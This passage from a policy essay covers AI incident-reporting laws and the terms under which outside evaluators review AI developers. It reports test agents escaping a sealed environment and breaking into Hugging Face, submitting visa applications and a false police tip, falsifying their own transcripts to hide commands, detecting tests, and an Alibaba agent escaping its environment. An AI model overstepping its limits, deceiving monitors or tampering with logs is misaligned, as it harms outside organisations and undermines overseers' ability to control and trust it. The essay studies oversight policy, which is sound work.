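| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | No automatic publication of incident reports |

California's law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the state keeps these summaries confidential.

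The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests but lets the state share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, which is a form of watchdog access. If OpenAI had been required to report the Hugging Face break-in to California, the public would have been entitled only to an anonymised account in the following year's summary, far less than OpenAI and Hugging Face published voluntarily.

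New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of developers' compliance.

### Why California and Europe treated Hugging Face differently

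California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

The Californian law's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why. Of the four kinds it covers, two involve death or bodily injury, caused in one case by theft of a model or unauthorised access to it, and in the other by a developer losing control of it. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported that the break-in at Hugging Face injured anyone or did damage on that scale.

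The fourth kind doesn't require any harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The officials' reading is reasonable, because getting past a barrier isn't necessarily deception and the agents that escaped the sealed environment were taking part in a test, though their escape arguably comes close to this kind.

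The EU AI Act also defines serious incidents by their results, but its threshold is much lower. Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment counts, as does serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for each type of incident. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the code, and most likely notified the EU because of this category. California mostly requires reports only when people are hurt or losses are enormous, while the European code requires developers to report a serious breach even if it causes neither.

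Neither system would clearly have covered the visa applications or the false police tip, which did no serious harm. Anthropic told the police nine days after it discovered the tip, which would have met a 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one. The 72 days before it found the tip would not have counted under a law like California's, because the deadline runs from discovery. Under such a law, a developer that rarely searches its logs will face few deadlines. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that California's law does not define "discover".

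### The White House's demand

On 4 October, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's term for AI). Five days later, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents, the task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the demand in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A spokesman said the process was "not optional".

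The demand probably had no legal force. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the administration did not say how it would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. Two days later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reports. The task force was therefore still considering whether to require reports eight days after its spokesman had described them as compulsory.

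AI developers may comply with the White House's vague demand for notification because the government is a customer and a possible regulator. But a vague demand can make people less candid if they can't tell what will happen to them after they report. Pilots who report to NASA know the conditions under which they will avoid a fine. The White House gave AI developers no comparable promise, and warned them that it would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility.

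Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a June bill in Congress that would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. Congress would then receive some of the worst findings automatically, whereas it now has to ask for them by letter and may not get an answer.

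### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful agents. They were the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their definitions:

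- A **control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits or security measures that its operator has imposed.
- A **near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Unlike California's definition, this one doesn't depend on what happened to anyone outside the company. As Hoefer observes, the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, even though the State Department processed none of them. The police tip is a harder case because the model's instructions did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. But the definition also covers implicit limits, and most people would assume that a model being tested is not allowed to lie to homicide detectives.

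The definition excludes an agent that misbehaves because an attacker has tricked it, since the agencies count it as following the attacker's instructions. This exclusion makes sense for studying why agents exceed their limits by themselves. It is less helpful to an affected organisation, which suffers the same damage either way and may not know the cause. The TechRadar article criticises the practices for this reason and because they are written mainly for developers rather than for the organisations their agents might affect.

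The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes what the agencies recommend that developers disclose, and to whom. A developer should notify every organisation whose systems its agent compromised, even if the agent only passed through them, and give the people dealing with the damage a timeline and transcripts. It should report to the government whatever the law already requires, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. It should also share details with the public as early as feasible "where appropriate", which leaves that decision with the developer.

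The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. These may matter more than any of the notification rules because a complete log, like the radar tracks around Reagan National, doesn't depend on anyone's candour. People can still leave the log unsearched or describe its contents vaguely, but a later investigator can check it.

NIST plans more guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* lists planned work on incidents involving AI agents and on how organisations should share information about incidents.

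### Who might get protection from lawsuits

A frank account of an incident explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer notes that such an account could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The legal article *Off-Script* advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the results out of court. It also notes that the federal practices do not mention legal privilege.

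On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to an administration spokesperson's statement relayed by CNA. CNA describes this separately from national standards for developers to report safety incidents, on which Michael reported progress. By this account, the legal protection would cover organisations that attackers target with AI, but not a developer whose agent broke into a bank.

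That distinction is easy to defend, because a bank that reports an attack is usually a victim, while a developer may have caused the harm by testing an agent carelessly. But the argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies more strongly to the developer, which has more to lose by reporting and is more likely to be the only one who knows what happened. A 2015 law that was due to expire in December protects companies that share information about digital threats.

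On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for a law that would require developers to notify it rapidly of incidents and let independent evaluators examine their models, with a new regulator to enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on the same day the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. These included both exploring protections that would support the reporting of incidents and near misses, and considering changes to the criminal law. According to UA.News, those changes could include an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm.

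These two recommendations conflict unless the law limits how the government may use a report. An engineer who candidly explains that a test had poor safeguards could be supplying evidence for a prosecution. The announcement of the planned law mentioned no limit on the use of companies' disclosures. Aviation solves a similar problem by excluding crimes and accidents from its promise of leniency. Australia could protect reports of near misses but not of gross negligence.

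### Three plans for sharing incidents

GovAI's brief recommends that governments widen the legal duty to report. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is when most of the incidents described here occurred. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the fault and share the lessons with the rest of the industry, and someone would check that they had made the changes. GovAI also suggests trying a safe harbour to encourage early and candid reports.

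The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for a narrower reporting duty in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. It says governments should define reportable incidents precisely and tie them to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, because too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. The Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary channels, and it says taking part in them should not create a duty to report to the government.

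The Forum already runs such a channel. Under an agreement from March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. They may use this information only for safety and security. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at its members, but the paper does not describe any. The arrangement resembles the exchange of warnings among American nuclear operators, but it lacks the visiting inspectors who check what each operator has left out.

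The Forum and GovAI disagree most about near misses. A threshold based on harm would have excluded the false police tip, which did no harm only because a spam filter worked. It would also exclude most of the events that regulators could learn from before a disaster. But "near miss" could cover thousands of trivial events in a company that runs tests all day. Requiring companies to report serious near misses individually and the rest as totals would reduce the number of reports while still warning regulators.

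The Forum also objects to deadlines so short that companies must report before they understand what happened. The objection is fair if companies can file only one report, but they can report in stages. The bill in Congress would allow a first notice followed by a fuller account, and the European code similarly has initial, intermediate and final reports.

The third plan comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects. Its proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect confidential reports from participating organisations and might later publish some findings and advice, if that seemed safe. Governments could observe but would have no control. The pilot Gabriel Accascina, writing on CircleID, welcomes the idea but asks whose safety would be considered in deciding what to publish. He wants lessons to be public by default, with narrow and time-limited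 exceptions, and does not want the company whose system failed to be the only judge. He also notes that the plan has no trusted public body that, like NASA in aviation, neither regulates the industry nor competes in it.

### Incidents that nobody else can see

Justin Flores, a reader, replied to Accascina that pilots and AI developers are in very different positions. Pilots report partly because it earns them limited immunity, and Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same after the summer's break-ins. Controllers and radar operators can also see when an aircraft is in the wrong place, whether or not the pilot reports it. An AI developer may be the only one who can see what its agent did, so a body that relies on voluntary reports has little leverage over it.

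Flores cited an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that got out of its environment. A firewall detected the activity, and staff assumed it was an ordinary attack until they matched the times in the firewall's records with their training records. The company mentioned the episode in a long research paper, and the press didn't report it for months. Accascina conceded that this was a good point and answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

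That answer is true but does not meet the objection, since a common record is of little use if it omits the worst incidents. A better answer is that many incidents leave traces outside the developer's systems. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and CNA reports that developers disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them. By the TechRadar writer's count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party, whose logs the developer can't alter. Flores is right about the other half, which stayed inside the developer's systems.

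Whether a safe harbour encourages a developer to search for past incidents depends partly on how likely outsiders are to discover them. Suppose that searching old test logs costs $1 million and will reveal one incident, which will cost another $5 million in legal trouble and bad publicity if the developer reports it. If the developer doesn't search, there is a 10% chance that an outsider will discover the incident, which would cost the company $20 million. Not searching therefore has an expected cost of $2 million, compared with $6 million for searching and reporting. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $500,000 would make searching cheaper, at $1.5 million. But if the chance of outside discovery were only 2%, not searching would have an expected cost of $400,000. Even removing the whole cost of reporting would then not make searching worthwhile, because the search alone costs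 $1 million.

Real companies have other reasons to look for incidents, since they need to know what their models do before selling them, and Anthropic did search and publish without a safe harbour. But a company short of time or money might not. GovAI's proposals to preserve data and to trace agents more reliably to the companies that run them would make discovery more likely, which a safe harbour needs to work. A regulator could also require developers to search their logs at fixed intervals and report how many they had searched, so that a company that found nothing would still have to show that it had looked.

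## AI evaluations and the fight over what outside reviewers may publish

A developer that searches its own logs for incidents decides how thoroughly to search, and outsiders can check its work only with its permission. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving small teams of outside reviewers access to systems and records that the public cannot see. The companies and the reviewers then had to settle who would decide what the reviewers could publish.

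### Testing a model and examining a company

Most outside evaluators have used AI models much as customers do. The developer lets them send tasks to a model over the internet, usually shortly before release, and they record how well it performs. The tasks might test whether the model can break into a computer or help someone make a weapon. Some developers also supply a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do.

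These tests reveal far more about the model than about the company. Developers now use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks of this use depend on the company's own systems, such as the permissions it gives a model and the monitoring that should catch misbehaviour. Someone who tests the model from outside can't examine either.

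In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the developer, usually in its offices, with much the same access as an employee who does similar work. They can try to get a harmful action past the monitoring software, interview the engineers who run it and read the records of earlier alarms. They can then check each source against the others. If engineers say they review every alarm within an hour, for example, the evaluators can search the records for alarms that went unread for longer.

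Embedded evaluators can also study versions of a model saved during training. As OpenAI trained o3, the rate at which the model's output mentioned that it might be undergoing a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model that detects a test may behave better during it. Charnock and colleagues warn that some worrying behaviours can persist but become invisible by the end of training, so an evaluator who sees only the finished model may miss them.

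The candour argument applies here too. Employees may tell an embedded reviewer about concerns they have not raised with management. They may also censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations to channels the reviewer can't read. There have been too few embedded assessments to show which effect is larger.

Developers have a good security reason to prefer reviewers on their premises, because remote evaluators keep keys to the models on their own computers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to models that were already public, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who use the developer's laptops reduce this risk, but they may also have to leave the evidence with the developer, like the NRC inspectors who read INPO's evaluations without copying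 them.

### Six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems, at Anthropic. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees had substantial access to internal systems and staff, and spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

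The second assessment came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail, which makes it the best available account of outside reviewers' access to an AI developer.

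The investigation covered what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and earlier incidents during training. The reviewers could therefore explain why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner or was likely to stop the next attack. By contrast, when the NTSB investigated the collision over Washington, it put the FAA's decisions first among the causes.

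OpenAI first invited the reviewers for two days, from 29 to 31 July. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and on 15 and 16 August OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

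The extra visits let the reviewers correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a phase of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work.

METR does not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything. OpenAI was itself still investigating the incident, and the reviewers praised how readily it answered questions and shared data. But they got the fuller transcripts because they were expert enough to notice the gaps and OpenAI was willing to fill them. Less skilled reviewers, or reviewers working with a less cooperative company, might have published after two days without the fuller transcripts.

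Even the fuller data had limits. Charnock and colleagues note that the reviewers couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. AI systems may also be able to falsify their own logs. The agents under investigation had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and had done so in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated, always on a small scale.

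The day before the first visit, METR had published its view of the access such investigations need. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, it suggested removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changed. At OpenAI, investigators could not examine the earlier incidents in training.

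### What OpenAI removed and what the reviewers softened

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The reviewers' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. It cited intellectual property in each case.

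The first page of the public report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers who can't see the missing passages still learn whether the reviewers think they matter, though its value depends on the reviewers feeling free to complain.

OpenAI also commented on the rest of the text, and in response the reviewers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting it, but they stand by their conclusions.

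Few watchdogs admit that needing another invitation puts pressure on them, and METR's admission makes its report more credible. But readers can't tell how much harsher the report would have been without that pressure.

An invented example shows how strong the pressure to soften findings can be, even on a reviewer who cares only about safety. Suppose a blunt report leads a company to fix ten weaknesses but leaves only a 50% chance of another invitation, while a gentle report leads it to fix eight and leaves a 90% chance. If the same odds apply after every visit, the blunt reviewer can expect 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 visits and 20 repairs, while the gentle one can expect ten visits and 80 repairs. The blunt reviewer achieves more only if the chance of another invitation is above 87.5%. If a law guaranteed each reviewer ten visits, the blunt one would achieve 100 repairs and the gentle one 80. This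 calculation leaves out the effect on people who read the gentle report and conclude that the company is safer than it is.

METR returned to OpenAI for a three-week review, again with Redwood, and published the results on 22 October. The reviewers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents. The August report evidently didn't end the relationship, but one return visit isn't enough to tell whether a harsher report would have.

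### "Without editorial control"

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators permanently and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters, which spoke to two people familiar with the talks. As late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One source said the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

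Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators that had worked with the company before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but with new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

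Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, because a right to approve a report is editorial control even if it lasts only until the two sides trust each other. That right also gives a new evaluator a reason to please the company, which decides when the trial period ends. OpenAI's position is close to the terms METR accepted in the summer, and how much it restricts evaluators depends on what OpenAI counts as confidential. A contract that Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

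The fear of leaks is reasonable, because a few people who have seen how two rival companies train their models would know things worth a great deal of money. But a ban on working for two developers at once would harm safety. Each of the few qualified evaluators would come to depend on a single host and would find it harder to notice that one company has a safeguard that another lacks. INPO's evaluators can make that comparison because they visit every American nuclear plant. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with a competitor, which would address much of the same fear. American bank examiners in some senior posts already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

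In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the developers and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation may be the hardest to enforce, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew its arrangement with the evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

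### Who pays the reviewer

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, but for the Hugging Face investigation it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. The credits probably gave OpenAI little influence, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR depends on OpenAI much more for access than for money.

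Anthropic chose Faculty, a different kind of organisation, as its first permanent evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. When Anthropic announced Faculty's role, Anthropic and Faculty had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. Reuters does not report who will pay for the work.

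If Anthropic pays Faculty, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat under which factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported false readings. Even if Anthropic doesn't pay, Faculty's parent company earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's products, and a damning report could hurt that business. Faculty may still be strict, since it has its own reputation to protect, and its chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. But Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and Faculty doesn't appear to meet that standard. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it may also have the right to approve Faculty's reports.

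### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure. At every level, the developer itself receives the full findings.

| Disclosure | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix anything |
| A statement that the review occurred | Which company, why and when | Readers may mistake the review itself for a good result |
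| A summary report | Scope, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't judge the evidence |
| A detailed report | Methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions | More sensitive material to remove, and more reason for developers to refuse |

A developer could also negotiate an exit clause, which would let it block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would read good reports in full and learn only the dates of bad reviews. Readers who knew about the clause would soon treat an announcement without findings as a bad sign.

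Charnock and colleagues recommend the fourth level, with a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could check the draft for errors and remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. The evaluators would otherwise control the text and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress.

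The last duty may be the most valuable part of the plan, because a public list of unanswered recommendations would pressure AI developers the way public complaints pressure Chinese regulators, while revealing little that a competitor could use.

The redaction rule is weaker than it looks because the plan doesn't say who would settle disputes over what a company may remove. The rule resembles one that Amodei proposed, which would let a company remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or dangerous to security. A source told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, competitors and safety researchers are both interested in how long an agent can work without supervision. A company could sincerely call that figure a trade secret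 while the evaluator sincerely believed that removing it hid the risk.

Some evidence suggests that companies can accept outside reviews without a veto over what is published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for a broader report on the risks of their models, and did not require their approval before publication. The published version still left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

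Frank reports also create legal risks for the companies that allow them. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer that invites evaluators in may be creating similar evidence against itself. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them.

### How much the reviewer has checked

A long report can still rest on a shallow review, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusions. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At each higher level they check more for themselves, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company.

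The first level matches best practice at the start of 2026, and Brundage and colleagues want it to be the minimum for all leading developers. The most advanced companies should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and consider the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly because nobody has the technical means to carry them out.

A company can do well on one scale and badly on the other. It could undergo a thorough audit and publish one sentence about it, or publish every detail of a superficial test. The investigation at OpenAI produced a detailed report, but the reviewers worked mainly from data that OpenAI had selected and did not examine the company's management. Readers learn little from a label such as "independently audited" unless it comes with both an assurance level and a disclosure level.

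Brundage and colleagues ask for less public disclosure than Charnock and colleagues do, arguing that many details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. The public could get a summary or redacted version of the report, while the full text would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full text could check whether the redactions were fair, but the public and rival evaluators could not.

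The paper also proposes more safeguards against auditors favouring the companies they review. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as the oversight board created after Enron inspects accounting firms. Conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, because a developer may alter its systems within days. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could expect business from such audits, including METR. This is a reason to have someone else set the auditors' standards, though it doesn't undermine the argument for checking companies' claims.

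### Government testers

A government laboratory that doesn't depend on AI developers for money may still need their permission. In 2023 and 2024, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test AI models, and both relied on developers to voluntarily give them access before release.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has published some results that name the model tested and some that don't. In May 2024 it reported that simple tricks could get around the safeguards of all five models it had examined, which it identified only by colours. Readers learned that the problem was general but not which company's model was worst. That November the two institutes published a joint report on a named model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers had defeated its built-in safeguards in most attempts, using tricks anyone could find online. Anthropic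 had released the model four weeks earlier, so the report could inform users but not delay the release. Anthropic continued to work with both institutes, which suggests that a government can publish an unflattering result without losing access to a company's models.

The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has since stopped publishing. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why the centre's reports on AI systems were no longer public. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

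The centre may simply have been unable to keep up, and nothing in the Associated Press' account shows that anyone suppressed a finding. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and his replacement a few months later, and it has had no permanent leader since. Some people hope that a closer connection to the White House will bring it more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. If the centre published its reports, outsiders could judge whether that was happening.

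The centre does have one advantage over private evaluators. Some companies, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, let anyone download their models, and in September 2025 the centre published a critical evaluation of several of DeepSeek's. It did not need the company's permission and did not risk losing access by criticising the models. It can't test the leading American models that way, because their developers keep them on their own computers.

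### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring outside audits. Under SB 315, a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the law that requires the framework. The European code of practice for AI developers also requires independent outside evaluators, but to test models.

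Under the Illinois audit requirement, a developer that dislikes this year's report must still hire an auditor next year. But the developer can choose a different firm, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract still has a reason to be lenient.

A law requiring a company to hire an auditor does not by itself let the public read the audit. Because the company's framework is public, outsiders who could also read the auditor's conclusions could compare the company's promises with its practice. If the company publishes only a certificate, as at the second of the four disclosure levels, outsiders will learn little more than that an audit took place. If the state receives the full report but the public does not, the audit becomes another form of watchdog access, and its value depends on whether the state has the staff to act on it.

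A compliance audit also checks a company only against its own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The same would be true of nuclear plants if inspectors checked only whether each plant met its own standard. Publishing the frameworks helps because it lets outsiders see which developers have promised little.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

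- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and make sure that they don't break into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four commitments requires a company to publish anything or to show the auditor's report to the government. The signatories added that it may make sense to turn them into law later.

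Reporting to the board is better than reporting to the managers whose work is under review, and directors can order expensive repairs. But when a nuclear plant does badly in a review, other operators and an insurer hear of it, while under the Accord perhaps nobody outside the company will. Directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may not bear most of the losses if a model harms people elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable for the committee to receive the findings first, but they should not stop there.

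In a television interview on 12 October, Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the president's AI task force, suggested a stronger version. According to MeriTalk, auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. That would give officials watchdog access, but the Accord gives them no such right. A month later, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

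The task force met the signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

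On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will check. This could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, but it could also leave the auditor with very little to examine before the committee's first review. The White House announced dates for the teams, auditors, controls and committees, but not for publishing any findings.
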